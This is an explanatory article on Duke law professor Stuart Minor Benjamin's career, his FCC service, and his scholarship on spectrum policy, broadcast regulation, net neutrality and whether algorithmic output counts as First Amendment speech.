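# Stuart Minor Benjamin: career and scholarship in telecommunications and First Amendment law

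## Who is Stuart Minor Benjamin, and what posts has he held?

Stuart Minor Benjamin is a law professor at Duke University in North Carolina. He works on telecommunications law, administrative law (the law on how government agencies act) and the First Amendment, the part of the US Constitution that protects freedom of speech and the press. He holds the William Van Alstyne Distinguished Professorship and co-directs the law school's Center for Innovation Policy.

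Much of his work concerns the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US agency that licenses broadcasters and regulates communications networks. He was the FCC's first Distinguished Scholar, from 2009 to 2011, and advised it between 2014 and 2016 on net neutrality (rules that require Internet providers to carry lawful traffic without blocking or favouring it). He is the lead author of a telecommunications casebook, a textbook built from court decisions and agency documents, which has had six editions since 2001.

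### Education and early legal work

Benjamin took a B.A. in history at Yale in 1987, taught English for a year in Wuhan, China, and returned to Yale, where he earned his law degree in 1991. According to his CV, *Stuart Minor Benjamin*, he spent that summer in the appellate section of the Justice Department's Environment Division, where he wrote the government's brief in a case about standing, or who is entitled to sue. He then clerked in Phoenix until 1992 for Judge William Canby of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states.

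That autumn he was a staff attorney at the Legal Resources Centre in Port Elizabeth (now Gqeberha), South Africa. He helped prepare for trial a land claim by the Mfengu of Tsitsikamma, a community forced off its land in 1977. He had worked in the country once before, in the summer of 1986, when he advised black South Africans in Johannesburg on immigration, labour and housing rights.

From 1992 to 1995 he was an attorney-advisor in the Office of Legal Counsel, the part of the Justice Department that advises the executive branch on what statutes and the Constitution allow and checks proposed legislation for constitutional problems. He also briefed and argued a takings case, about when the government owes compensation for property, before a federal appeals court. Much of the office's work never reaches a judge. Benjamin told senators in 2009 that the lawyers looked more carefully at a question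 when they knew no court would review it, "because we are the only stopgap." His testimony is printed in the Senate Committee on Indian Affairs' *Native Hawaiian Government Reorganization Act* (2010).

He clerked for Justice David Souter at the Supreme Court in 1995–96. The following year he worked for Laurence Tribe, the Harvard constitutional scholar, drafting appellate briefs and revisions to Tribe's treatise on constitutional law. Duke Law School's *Stuart M. Benjamin* lists these jobs without dates and puts the two clerkships together, but he practiced law for three years between them.

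### University posts

Benjamin began teaching in 1997 at the University of San Diego, where he was an associate professor until 2001. He visited the University of Pennsylvania in autumn 2000 and the University of Texas in spring 2001, and Texas then hired him as Rex G. & Edna Baker Professor in Constitutional Law. He moved to Duke in autumn 2003 and has stayed there, serving as associate dean for research from 2005 to 2018.

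Benjamin held Duke's Douglas Blount Maggs chair from 2009 to 2021 and took up the Van Alstyne chair in 2022. William Van Alstyne taught at Duke from 1965 to 2004 and was best known for his work on free speech, according to The Duke Chronicle's *William Van Alstyne, renowned legal scholar and former Duke Law professor, dies*. Duke University's *Stuart M. Benjamin*, which includes Benjamin's 2026 publications, still lists him as holding the chair.

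Benjamin has co-directed the Center for Innovation Policy since 2013. The center studies which policies encourage technological innovation that benefits society in the long run. Duke University also lists him as affiliated with its business school's innovation and entrepreneurship programme from 2018 to 2023. Outside law, he chairs the board of Starmount Company, a privately held real estate firm in Greensboro, North Carolina.

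### Testimony to Congress

Benjamin has testified to Congress at least three times, once on Native Hawaiian self-government and twice on how the FCC runs itself.

Benjamin testified before the Senate Committee on Indian Affairs on 6 August 2009 about S. 1011, a bill that set out a process for Native Hawaiians to organise a government that the federal government would recognise, much as it recognises Indian tribes. He had written about the constitutional problem in the *Yale Law Journal* in 1996. Courts review laws about tribal members leniently because they treat them as laws about a political group, but they review laws that classify people by race much more strictly. Much of the constitutional question therefore depends on whether Native Hawaiians, as the bill defined them, could count as a tribe.

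He called the question difficult. The bill required members to share only ancestry, and by his figures 40 per cent of Native Hawaiians lived outside Hawaii. There was also no obvious historical group to restore. The kingdom overthrown in 1893 had many non-Native citizens, westerners already lived in the islands when Kamehameha united them in 1810, and in 1778 the islands had separate rulers, which might point to several tribes. He asked the senators to imagine a law that made every Native American outside a tribe, from Butte to New Orleans, a member of a single new one. He guessed that the Supreme Court would strike it down.

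To fix the bill, Benjamin suggested limiting it to people who lived in Hawaii and had some connection with one another. Robin Danner of the Council for Native Hawaiian Advancement defended the bill's definition in her own statement to the Senate Committee on Indian Affairs. She argued that it was only a starting point, since the new government would set its own rules of citizenship, and she pointed to homestead associations and the island of Niihau as living Native communities. These communities are decent evidence of a bond among people in Hawaii, but much weaker evidence of a bond that includes the 40 per cent living elsewhere, whose inclusion Benjamin thought was the weakest part of the definition.

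The FCC hearings were before the House Subcommittee on Communications and Technology, which considered two draft bills on 11 July 2013, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Hearing on "Improving FCC Process"* (2013). Three witnesses, including former FCC commissioner Robert McDowell, supported the drafts. According to Benton's *Witnesses Divided Over Draft FCC Reform Bills*, Benjamin shared many of the concerns behind them but, like the other law professor on the panel, had problems with the text.

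He returned on 15 May 2015 for a hearing on a revised set of bills. Benjamin (2015), in *FCC Reauthorization*, thought these much better, chiefly because they required the FCC to write its own procedural rules instead of dictating them. His main objection, which he had also made in 2013, was to confining good reforms to the FCC. The Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on how federal agencies make rules, applies to all of them alike, so agencies learn from one another and courts build up a common body of law. He raised this objection even to the provision he liked best, which would have let commissioners confer in private. Existing law kept them from doing so, and they had to send their staffs to consult instead.

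Benjamin also raised concerns about procedure. When an agency proposes a rule, it publishes a notice, takes public comments and then decides. One provision called for the public to have a chance to answer any submission that arrived after the comment period. But each answer would itself be a late submission that others must be able to answer, so the process might never end. The FCC could prevent this by refusing all late submissions, but it would then be ignoring new data in a fast-moving industry. Another provision required the notice to contain the exact text of the proposed rule. Benjamin worried that the agency would then have made its important decisions before anyone had commented.

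Accepting most of these objections would have given the FCC more room to act. Benjamin told the subcommittee that he was consulting for the agency at the time, but that he had not discussed his testimony with anyone there and had no clients.

### The casebook

Benjamin and Speta (2015) trace their book, *Telecommunications Law and Policy*, to an earlier one by Tom Krattenmaker. Benjamin, Lichtman and Shelanski wrote the first edition (2001). Philip Weiser joined for the second (2006), and James Speta of Northwestern University had replaced Douglas Lichtman by the third.

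| Year | Title | Authors |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | *Telecommunications Law and Policy* | Benjamin, Lichtman, Shelanski |
| 2006 | Same, 2nd edition | Benjamin, Lichtman, Shelanski, Weiser |
| 2012 | Same, 3rd edition | Benjamin, Shelanski, Speta, Weiser |
| 2015 | Same, 4th edition | Benjamin, Speta |
| 2019 | *Internet and Telecommunications Regulation* | Benjamin, Speta |
| 2023 | Same, 2nd edition | Benjamin, Richman, Speta |

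The 2015 preface gives convergence as the main reason for covering broadcasting, cable, telephones and the Internet in one volume. Telephone and cable companies once ran different networks for different purposes, but now both can sell telephone service, television and broadband. A regulator can no longer decide how to treat a network by asking what service it was built for. Benjamin and Speta therefore invite students to ask what the best policy would be for networks of every kind, and then how the FCC could get near it while constrained by a 1934 statute and decades of earlier decisions.

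The 2015 edition has six parts, on spectrum, telephone monopoly, television, media ownership and antitrust, the Internet, and direct regulation of content. Each mixes court opinions and FCC orders with economics and commentary. An epilogue called "Why an FCC?" reprints two essays in favour of abolishing the agency.

The 2019 edition has a new title but keeps the book's six parts, according to matching contents pages on obalkyknih.cz, a Czech library database. It drops the epilogue, and its main addition is a chapter on Internet platforms. The chapter covers copyright, privacy, whether platforms resemble public utilities, and Section 230, the 1996 provision that shields platforms from civil liability for what their users post. Northwestern Law's *A Northwestern Perspective* lists Speta and Benjamin as the retitled book's authors.

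The major rewrite came in 2023, when Benjamin, Richman and Speta's *Internet and Telecommunications Regulation* cut the text from 1,274 pages to 840. LexisNexis' *Internet and Telecommunications Regulation* describes that edition as completely revised, focused on Internet services, and organized by regulatory themes such as competition, the First Amendment, and how state, national and international regulators divide power. The book still covers older telecommunications law, partly because Internet regulation builds on it.

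### The legal background

Spectrum is the range of radio frequencies usable for broadcasting, mobile phones and other wireless services. United States federal law allows people to use it for a limited time under a licence, but not to own it. Benjamin (2002), in *The Logic of Scarcity*, describes how the FCC distributes it. The agency first decides how much spectrum a service such as television or mobile telephony gets, and where. It then divides that block into licences (10 megahertz might become 100 licences of 100 kilohertz each), with limits on area and transmitter power to control interference. Finally, it chooses who gets each licence. For decades it compared rival applicants at hearings, but the law now requires it to auction most licences.

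The FCC must find that granting, renewing or transferring a licence serves the "public interest, convenience, and necessity". The statute does not define this public interest standard. From early on, regulators read it as permission to consider what a station broadcast, a kind of review that newspaper publishers do not face. Around 1930 the FCC's predecessor refused to renew the licences of a Kansas station whose owner, John Brinkley, prescribed his own medicines to listeners over the air, and a Los Angeles station that a preacher, Robert Shuler, used to attack Catholics, Jews and local officials. Courts upheld both refusals.

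The First Amendment limits such powers, but only where speech is involved. The first question is therefore whether the activity counts as speech at all, which lawyers call coverage. Competitors use words when they agree to fix prices, but a court will punish them without any First Amendment inquiry because price-fixing is not covered. Coverage is separate from validity, which is whether a particular law restricting covered speech can stand, as many do.

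When a law restricts speech covered by the First Amendment, its validity usually depends on heightened scrutiny, meaning close judicial review. Courts apply intermediate scrutiny to most laws that burden speech without regard to its content. The government must show that such a law serves an important interest and does not burden much more speech than necessary. The Supreme Court chose this test in 1994 for rules requiring cable systems to carry local broadcast stations, and upheld the rules three years later. Laws aimed at content normally face strict scrutiny, which few laws pass and which requires a compelling interest and the least restrictive means of serving it.

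Courts review broadcast regulation more leniently under the First Amendment, mainly because of *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. FCC* (1969). A Pennsylvania radio station had aired an attack on the journalist Fred Cook, and the FCC ordered it to give Cook time to reply. The Supreme Court upheld the order, the FCC's rules on personal attacks and political editorials, and the broader fairness doctrine, which required stations to cover public issues and present opposing views. The Court reasoned that there are too few frequencies for everyone who wants one, so the government may require licence holders to give others airtime. This argument is known as the scarcity rationale. In 1974 the Court struck down a Florida law that gave political candidates a similar right of reply in newspapers.

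In *FCC v. Pacifica Foundation* (1978), the Court held by five votes to four that the FCC could penalise a broadcast that was indecent but not legally obscene. A New York station had played George Carlin's "Filthy Words" monologue at about two in the afternoon, and a father complained that his young son had heard it. The majority based its decision on how broadcasts reach people inside their homes and how easily children can hear them, not on a shortage of frequencies. It kept the holding narrow, stressing the time of day and the likely audience. In *Reno v. ACLU* (1997), the Court declined to extend this treatment to the Internet.

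## What did he argue about the airwaves, and what did he do at the FCC?

Benjamin's early work on spectrum was about unused frequencies. In *The Logic of Scarcity*, he accepted the scarcity rationale for the sake of argument and concluded that the government usually violates the First Amendment when it keeps frequencies empty. He later argued about who should control spectrum and how to get it away from television stations, and the latter argument caused him trouble when he joined the FCC.

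### Idle frequencies and the First Amendment

His best example was low-power FM radio. Since the mid-1960s the FCC had kept three channels empty on each side of an FM station to prevent interference. If a station used 99.5, nobody else in the area could use 98.9, 99.1, 99.3, 99.7, 99.9 or 100.1. In 1999 the agency proposed putting small stations of 10 to 1,000 watts on some of these channels (full-power stations use 3,000 to 100,000 watts). After existing broadcasters objected, it approved a smaller plan in 2000 that limited the new stations to 100 watts and to the outermost channel on each side. The National Association of Broadcasters and National Public Radio still opposed the plan, and argued to Congress that interference would be worse than the FCC believed. That December, Congress passed a law that cut the number of possible stations by more than half.

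Benjamin thought the FCC had the better evidence. Engineering studies found no added interference on more than 99 per cent of receivers. Most of the others were clock radios and handheld sets, and their owners could restore reception by moving the radio about a foot. More than 400 older full-power stations already operated without the outermost buffer, and the FCC had received no complaints about them.

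The FCC also wasted spectrum by reserving it for a single service. In 1963 it set aside a large band for schools to transmit instructional television, and many schools received far more than they could use. Benjamin cites an Arizona academy with 24 students that had 24 megahertz but could use none of it, because canyon walls stood between the campus and the transmission tower.

To show why this raises a First Amendment problem, Benjamin imagined the same policy for printing presses. In his example, the government buys every press at full price, then returns them to private publishers under permanent, transferable licences. It awards the licences by lottery or auction so that no official judges what anyone prints. No court has ruled on such a scheme, but he expected courts to strike it down. Printing presses are tools of speech, so singling them out would trigger at least intermediate scrutiny,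 whereas seizing every garlic press would raise no free speech question. It is also hard to think of an important interest that the licences would serve.

If some publishers bought new presses and the government refused to license all of them, leaving a few idle, that would be worse, because it would limit how many people can publish. Benjamin also saw reasons to distrust a government with this power. Officials have more influence over publishers when licences are rare, and a government that sells licences may earn more by selling fewer. Existing publishers will lobby against competitors, and the harm a newcomer does them is easier to see than the loss of a newspaper that never opened.

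Spectrum regulation looks much like this. The government controls who may transmit, and people use spectrum almost entirely to communicate. What separates the two in the courts is the scarcity rationale, and Benjamin's argument starts from it:

1. Courts review broadcast regulation leniently because frequencies are scarce.
2. Leaving a usable frequency empty makes that shortage worse.
3. The shortage therefore gives courts no reason to be lenient about a decision to leave it empty.
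4. Without such a reason, ordinary intermediate scrutiny applies.
5. In most cases, the only interest important enough to pass that test is preventing nontrivial interference with other users.

The government could try to avoid this problem by giving up the scarcity rationale, but it would then lose its main justification for controlling spectrum more tightly than print. Benjamin looked for another justification and did not find one. The reasoning in *Pacifica*, about children and the home, might justify limits on what stations broadcast, but it has nothing to do with how many stations there are. Some scholars argue that broadcasters owe the public something in return for free licences, but that argument does not apply when nobody has received a licence. Calling spectrum public property is circular, because the government's control is what needs justifying.

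Benjamin argued that Supreme Court precedent did not require lenient review of all spectrum regulation. The Court had relied on scarcity in *NBC v. United States* (1943) to uphold FCC rules that limited networks' control over local stations, and it relied on scarcity again in *Red Lion*. But neither case involved an empty frequency, Benjamin wrote, and in *NBC* the Court itself warned against "wasteful use" of radio. He also pointed out that the FCC had partly relied on scarcity when it defended its penalty in *Pacifica*, yet the Court based its decision on other grounds. If scarcity made all broadcast regulation subject to lenient review, he reasoned, the Court could have said so in a sentence or two.

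He also did not think the FCC's power to choose among applicants implied a power to refuse them all. When ten people want the same frequency, the government has to refuse nine of them, but it doesn't have that reason to refuse one person who wants an empty frequency and would not interfere with anyone.

This is a persuasive reading of the cases, but no court had adopted it. In *Grid Radio v. FCC* (2002), a federal appeals court rejected an unlicensed broadcaster's challenge to the FCC's earlier ban on low-power stations, and described the ban as resting on scarcity. Benjamin thought the court drew the wrong conclusion from scarcity. The decision is fairly weak evidence against his reading, because the broadcaster had never applied for a licence and so had to show that the ban was indisputably unlawful. Benjamin conceded that his own arguments would not meet that standard.

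He then considered the reasons a government might give, under intermediate scrutiny, for leaving spectrum unused. He argued that it need not save a frequency for a better use later, because using a frequency does not wear it out and the government can take it back when the better use arrives. If the government fears that licence holders would become too powerful to remove, it is relying on its own unwillingness to stand up to them. Harm to existing stations from competition does not justify keeping spectrum idle unless it endangers a whole industry. He also distinguished spectrum from land, because people can enjoy an empty field as a park or a view but get no enjoyment from an unused frequency.

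That leaves interference, and Benjamin would not count all of it. Even a light switch emits some radio energy, so if any interference were enough, the government would always win. He would also disregard interference that people can easily fix, as with the clock radios. He did not say how judges should decide disputed facts about interference, which is a significant gap. The two sides in the low-power fight disagreed about those facts, so a court applying his test would have had to choose between the FCC's engineers and the broadcasters who had persuaded Congress.

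### Private owners or a commons

Benjamin took government control of spectrum as given in the 2002 article. In *Spectrum Abundance and the Choice Between Private and Public Control* (2003), he argued that private ownership would be more efficient.

The economist Ronald Coase had already proposed in 1959 that the government sell spectrum like any other property. When he testified to the FCC, the first question a commissioner asked was whether this was "all a big joke". By 2003 many economists agreed with Coase, and the FCC was giving some licence holders more freedom to choose what services to offer. The newer idea was a commons, a large band of spectrum that nobody owns. Its supporters included the legal scholars Yochai Benkler and Lawrence Lessig.

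Open access normally fails because too many people transmit at once and their signals interfere. Supporters of a commons thought technology had solved this because low-power devices could relay each other's messages, so each new device would add capacity as well as traffic. They also doubted that private owners would build such networks, partly because buying enough spectrum from many small owners would be expensive.

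Benjamin replied that these networks would not really be open, because they depend on significant control over which devices may transmit. Either the government or a private owner would have to set the rules. The government could avoid the cost of buying up small pieces by selling spectrum in large blocks from the start. Companies would try harder to build good networks, though they would also want monopolies. The government would not create a private monopoly, but it moves slowly and is vulnerable to lobbying. He thought private control was better on balance, especially because the new networks might not work. If they failed, a private owner could switch the spectrum to another use, and shareholders would bear the loss instead of taxpayers.

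The point about rules for devices is the strongest of these, because freedom from control was much of a commons' appeal. The comparison between companies and the government seems more evenly balanced. Selling spectrum in large blocks solves one problem but also makes it easier for a few companies to hold most of it.

### Hastening the end of broadcasting

*Evaluating the FCC's National Television Ownership Cap* (Benjamin, 2004) examines a rule that limits the share of the country's television households one company's stations can reach. The FCC raised the limit from 35 to 45 per cent in June 2003, after receiving more than 750,000 comments, most of them opposed to relaxing its ownership rules. Congress set it at 39 per cent the following January. The rule counts every home that can receive a station's signal, whether or not anyone there is watching, so less than 1 per cent of Americans might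 be watching a company at the limit at a given moment.

Benjamin thought most objections to the increase had little to do with the rule, which mainly affects who can refuse to show a network's programme. Networks such as CBS own some of the stations that carry their shows, and other companies own the rest. These independent affiliates sometimes refuse a show, often because they think it will offend local viewers. If networks could own more stations, they would face fewer refusals and could more reliably promise a national audience, which would help them compete with cable.

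He favoured the lower limit because it would hurt the networks. He thought broadcast television had done more harm than good, and he wanted its spectrum to go to more valuable uses. Cultural conservatives and liberal groups also opposed the increase, though few of them would have shared his reason.

Benjamin (2009), in *Roasting the Pig to Burn Down the House*, turned this into a general strategy. He would have preferred to move the spectrum directly to other services but feared this was unrealistic. His second choice was to support bad regulations that would make television broadcasting unprofitable and so hasten its end.

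The ideal rule would make stations waste a lot of money without changing what they did. A rule that helped to entrench broadcasting on the airwaves would defeat his purpose, however much it cost. A rule that improved stations' programmes would presumably also be worse for his purpose, because it would give people a reason to want broadcasting to survive.

The essay's subtitle, "A Modest Proposal", recalls Jonathan Swift's satire about eating children. In its abstract, Benjamin asked how serious the proposal was and answered, "Not entirely, but mostly." In *Roasting the Pig to Burn the House*, a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, he hoped readers would find the essay "modestly amusing" but said it had a serious point.

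An official who followed Benjamin's advice would have to hide the motive, because the FCC must give public reasons for its rules and wasting broadcasters' money is not an acceptable one. This problem mattered much more once Benjamin worked at the FCC.

### The Distinguished Scholar

Benjamin joined the FCC in December 2009. He worked in its strategic planning office on spectrum reform, First Amendment issues and long-term strategy, according to the agency. C-SPAN's *Federal Communications Commission Philosophy* (2010) describes the job as offering a philosophical perspective on policy. Broadcasting & Cable's *Stuart Benjamin* reports that he told C-SPAN he advised the chairman, Julius Genachowski, on which proceedings to launch, but that more of his job was arguing both sides of an issue to counter groupthink.

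The FCC was then looking for spectrum for wireless broadband, and broadcasters feared it would take theirs. TV Tech's *Roasting the Regulators To Burn Down the House* called the appointment the agency's "most blatant thumb-nosing at broadcasting to date". Lung, a television engineer, reported in *Stuart Benjamin and the TV Broadcast Spectrum* that broadcasters were citing the 2004 article as evidence that the FCC was deliberately putting them at a disadvantage. He recommended the article to readers, but summarised it as a call to use regulation to shrink local broadcasting. That fits the 2009 essay better, since the 2004 article was about a single ownership limit.

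Representative Greg Walden, an Oregon Republican and former broadcaster, called driving stations out with costly rules "an abomination". He also wrote to Genachowski to ask exactly what Benjamin's role was, as Eggerton reported in *Rep. Walden Takes Aim at FCC's Distinguished Scholar*. Walden wanted assurance that the FCC would propose broadcast rules on their merits and not to "sabotage broadcasters". He said people would always wonder about the motive behind a new rule on local programming, public interest duties or ownership. His worry was reasonable given what the essay recommended, but he was objecting to what Benjamin had written as a professor, not to anything he had done at the agency.

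Benjamin had support from both parties at the FCC. Genachowski, a Democrat, welcomed him at a commission meeting. Robert McDowell, a Republican commissioner and Duke graduate, called him "a terrific pick" and said he could not think of anyone better, according to the Benton Institute's *Benjamin Gets Bipartisan Shout-Out At FCC meeting*.

Benjamin answered his critics on C-SPAN in late January 2010. He stressed that his views on spectrum were his own, and said of the FCC's position, "We are not going to force any broadcasters off the air." Any effort to reclaim spectrum would be voluntary. He said he "really meant" in the essay that spectrum should be open to flexible use, so that people could choose television or something else without the FCC deciding for them. He did not feel strongly about how to achieve this. If stations could use their spectrum however they liked, some would call it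 a windfall, and if the government took it back, broadcasters would call it unfair. He guessed that the outcome would be somewhere in between.

This was a fair account of his goal, which is consistent with the 2003 article, but it left out his method. He had recommended costly rules, even if only as a second-best option.

Broadcasting & Cable quotes Benjamin as saying that he had "never found *Red Lion* persuasive", because spectrum is no more uniquely scarce than printing presses. He therefore rejected any affirmative duties for broadcasters that depend on scarcity, a position broadcasters might have liked. He thought the reasoning in *Pacifica* was stronger and had never argued that the indecency rules were unconstitutional.

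According to the same report, he said he had not written about media ownership because the answer depends on data he did not have. As reported, this is wrong, because the 2004 article discusses an ownership limit for more than 70 pages. He may have meant cross-ownership, where one company owns different kinds of media in the same area, since that was the example he gave.

Benjamin left the post in 2011, and Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard professor of law and computer science, succeeded him, according to the Berkman Center's *FCC Chairman Julius Genachowski Announces Jonathan Zittrain as FCC Distinguished Scholar*. Congress authorised a voluntary "incentive auction" of television spectrum in 2012, and the FCC completed it in 2017. Stations could offer to give up their frequencies for a payment, funded by wireless companies' bids for the same spectrum. The FCC then moved many of the remaining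 stations to new channels to clear a continuous block for mobile use. Broadcasters who sold made money from licences that many had originally received free, but they had to give up spectrum to do so.

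## When does he think handling data counts as speech?

Benjamin thinks that handling data counts as speech when someone uses it to send a message with content, which he calls substantive communication. Merely carrying other people's data does not count. In the first of two linked articles, *Transmitting, Editing, and Communicating* (2011), he concluded that Internet providers do not speak when they move their customers' data. In the second, *Algorithms and Speech* (2013), he concluded that much of the output of algorithms, such as a page of search results, is speech, because when people decide what message to send, it remains their message even if a machine carries out the decision.

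Courts apply heightened scrutiny to laws that restrict speech, and almost every business now sends data. In a 2016 Volokh Conspiracy post, *Providing Internet access isn't speech*, Benjamin warned that if all data transmission counted as speech, judges would routinely strike down rules for a "huge and growing range of activity".

### Where the test comes from

Benjamin asked how far a lawyer or judge could get with a "basic legal toolkit", mainly Supreme Court decisions, without choosing a theory of why speech deserves protection. Scholars disagree about the reason, with some stressing democratic debate and others the search for truth or self-expression.

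This method works better for carriers than for algorithms. Benjamin found that every leading theory would cover fewer activities than the toolkit does, so a company that only carries data would lose under all of them. His conclusion about algorithms depends much more on precedent, which someone who prefers a narrower theory can reject. He acknowledged this in the 2013 introduction, which The Volokh Conspiracy's *Prof. Stuart Benjamin on Algorithms and Speech* reprints. But he thought that any principled way of excluding algorithms would force the Court to rewrite much of its law, and that algorithms were not a strong enough reason to do so.

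Benjamin relied most on the precedent of *Turner Broadcasting System v. FCC* (1994), the case about cable companies that had to carry local stations. All nine Justices agreed that cable operators are speakers. The Court said that they "engage in and transmit speech", and it pointed to their own programmes and their choice of channels. Benjamin argued in *Choosing which cable channels to provide is speech, but offering Internet access is not*, published on The Volokh Conspiracy, that the Court would not have needed to mention those choices if transmission were enough to make someone a speaker.

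He also argued that if transmission were speech, "Ma Bell", the old telephone monopoly, would have missed a winning argument against its duties as a common carrier (a business that must serve everyone on equal terms), even though it could afford the best lawyers in the country. This argument is somewhat persuasive, but the Court protected less speech for much of that period and did not extend protection to advertising until 1976.

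The idea of a message comes from *Spence v. Washington* (1974). A student had hung an American flag upside down with a peace symbol taped to it to protest against the Vietnam War. The Court protected the display because he intended to convey a particular message and viewers were very likely to understand it. According to notes published as *HLR symposium on freedom of the press* (2014), Benjamin told a Harvard symposium that year that someone must be trying to send a substantive message and a listener must be able to recognise it. He said the Court had never excluded such a communication from the First Amendment, apart from a short list of exceptions, and had refused in recent cases to add to that list.

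Even so, Benjamin suggested two places where courts could reasonably limit coverage. One is editing that is neither obvious nor disclosed. At the symposium he gave the example of a bulletin board whose operators secretly delete messages they dislike. Readers cannot tell that anyone has expressed a view, so it is reasonable to say that nobody has communicated one.

He would also consider leaving laws out of First Amendment review if they single out speakers but do not regulate their speech. One example is a limit on what cable companies charge subscribers. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, had let cable companies challenge such limits under the First Amendment, and Benjamin told the symposium that this was a mistake.

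The Supreme Court has not settled how to treat these laws. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), it upheld a law that banned TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese owner gave up control. The Court assumed without deciding that the First Amendment applied, and admitted it had no clear framework for laws that regulate something other than expression but fall mostly on speakers. In their 2025–2026 casebook supplement, Benjamin, Richman and Speta reprint the decision and ask students for the best argument against applying the First Amendment at all.

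### Internet providers and search engines

Under Benjamin's test, a company that connects its customers to the whole Internet is not speaking. It resembles FedEx, which carries documents that contain speech but adds no message of its own. He told the symposium that a company that only transmits bits is not a speaker, whether or not it is called a common carrier.

A company that offers only family-friendly websites is speaking, because it tells customers through its selection what it considers suitable. A courier that delivered only to and from Democratic groups would probably be speaking too, because each delivery would signal to the recipient that the sender shared their politics.

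Internet providers care most about being able to charge more for faster delivery, which Benjamin says is not speech. FedEx also charges more for speed, and many other businesses charge more for better service. If setting a price counted as speech, nearly all commercial regulation would raise a First Amendment question.

Yochai Benkler, who supports a spectrum commons, objected at the symposium that a cable company could easily advertise faster Netflix and would then have a message that customers recognise. Benjamin replied that preferring a video service because it pays more is different from preferring it because one likes it. Susan Crawford, a law professor who wanted Internet providers to fall outside the First Amendment altogether, pointed out that money is also how channels get onto cable.

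Benjamin's reply was weak, because he had just said that a profit motive makes no difference. Jeff Bezos might have bought the *Washington Post* purely as an investment, and what the paper published would still be speech. Benjamin gave a better reason in his 2011 article, which he quoted again in 2017. He argued that a price for faster service has nothing to do with what the company is pricing, whether bits or oil. That argument works for a provider that sells speed to anyone who pays, but less well for one that favours Netflix alone and advertises the fact. Benjamin's written comment on Crawford's paper is *Common Sense and Key Questions* (2014).

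By contrast, Benjamin thinks search ranking counts as speech. A search engine's engineers decide what makes a page useful, and they use the order of the results to tell users which pages best meet that standard. Software applies their judgement to billions of pages they will never read, but Benjamin still considers the judgement theirs. In *Zhang v. Baidu* (2014), a federal court in New York similarly protected the Chinese company's search results. Benjamin's first suggested limit might still matter, since a search engine could push down certain pages without anyone noticing.

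First Amendment coverage would not exempt search companies from ordinary law. Labour law, tax law and most antitrust law apply to newspapers without raising any free speech question, and Benjamin would treat speakers that use algorithms the same way.

### The net neutrality litigation

Benjamin helped put this distinction into federal policy. He consulted for the FCC on its 2015 net neutrality rules, working on both the order and its legal defence. When he wrote about the case in 2016, he disclosed this work and invited readers to weigh his views with it in mind.

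The rules applied only to services that reach substantially all of the Internet. A provider that offered an edited selection of websites would be a speaker, and the rules would not apply to that service.

Some of the companies challenging the rules argued that the rules forced providers to transmit messages they might not want to carry. The D.C. Circuit rejected this argument in 2016. Techdirt's *SCOTUS Nominee Kavanaugh Bought Verizon's Silly Argument* quotes the court's reasoning that a provider does not "speak" when it gives neutral access to the Internet, and that its users do not think it does. At the time, courts deferred to agencies on many questions of statutory meaning but not on constitutional ones, so the FCC had to persuade the judges on this point without deference.

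In 2017 the full court declined to rehear the case. Brett Kavanaugh, who joined the Supreme Court the following year, dissented. He argued that Internet providers and cable operators do the same kind of work, sometimes over the same wires. A cable operator is a speaker when it decides whether to carry the sports channel ESPN, so he saw no reason to treat an Internet provider's decision about ESPN.com differently.

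Benjamin replied the same day, arguing that the two kinds of company behave differently. Cable operators choose channels, but Internet providers generally do not choose websites, presumably because too few customers want them to. Kavanaugh was relying on what providers could do, while Benjamin was relying on what they actually did. Benjamin's reading fits *Turner* better, because the Court there described choices that cable operators were already making. Kavanaugh's concern is also less serious because the rules still allowed providers to become editors.

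The FCC repealed the rules in a 2018 order and restored them in 2024, but the Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, struck down the new version in 2025. The court based its decision on the FCC's powers under the statute and did not address the First Amendment question.

### Criticism from Wu and Kaminski

Tim Wu, a law professor at Columbia, thought that a test based on messages covers far too much. In *Machine Speech*, Wu (2013) used the example of a car alarm. It runs a program that determines when to send a particular message, and everyone nearby understands it. By the logic of *Spence*, a car alarm is speech, which Wu considered absurd.

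Wu wanted courts to ask what a communication is for. In his reading, they already deny First Amendment coverage to businesses that merely carry or process information, and to tools that use information to perform a task, such as navigational charts. He therefore distinguished "speech products", such as newspapers and video games, from "communication tools". Hemingway wrote *The Sun Also Rises* on a Royal typewriter, for example, but that did not make the typewriter company the speaker. Wu also classed Twitter's handling of its users' tweets as a communication tool, and he considered search engines a hard case.

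Wu and Benjamin agree about couriers and telephone companies but disagree about output that both performs a task and conveys someone's judgement, such as a list of search results. The car alarm example is weaker than it looks, because an ordinary noise rule would probably survive even if alarms counted as speech. But Benjamin told the symposium that First Amendment coverage was "a big deal" even under the fairly mild scrutiny of *Turner*, because an agency that expects a challenge has to make different arguments and may drop its more marginal proposals. This supports Wu's worry about bringing large areas of commerce under the First Amendment.

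Legal scholar Margot Kaminski reviewed Benjamin's argument in *From Google to Tolstoy Bot* (2014), published in the online journal Jotwell. She found his case for protecting search results convincing under current law, but corrected him on one point of history. The Supreme Court had in the past denied First Amendment protection to some messages, such as entertainment and advertising.

Kaminski's main criticism was that Benjamin's test depends on a human speaker who intends to send a message. He had suggested that if an AI stopped being a tool and became more independent, its link to any human speaker might be too weak for the First Amendment to apply. Kaminski imagined an autonomous "Tolstoy Bot" whose novels readers can't tell from a person's. She argued that if the government banned them, readers would lose as much as if it had banned Tolstoy, and would see the ban as censorship. She also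 noted how hard it is to say when a program stops being a tool.

The most serious problem with Benjamin's approach is that he gives little weight to readers and listeners, who most obviously lose when a government suppresses a text. Other scholars have since started from the listener. *Listeners' Choices Online* (2025) proposes regulating each kind of platform in whatever way gives listeners the most control over what they receive, and it groups broadband with telephones and email as a delivery service. Benjamin could accept that classification of broadband, though he reaches it by asking whether the provider is saying anything.

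### Artificial intelligence

Benjamin (2021) returned to the subject in *The First Amendment and Algorithms*, published in a handbook on the law of algorithms. He argued that words or pictures that would be speech if a person produced them are equally speech if a human-created algorithm produces them, provided that humans make the decisions that underlie the output.

In 2023 he thought that chatbots met this condition. He said in Duke Law Magazine's *AI and Speech* that large language models, the systems behind tools such as ChatGPT, "are not reasoning on their own" and are still programs that people create. He therefore thought regulating them would raise the same First Amendment questions as regulating Google's algorithms. That description of the models is now out of date because AI systems can carry out long software tasks on their own. This weakens the factual basis for his view but not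 his test, which already allowed for more independent machines.

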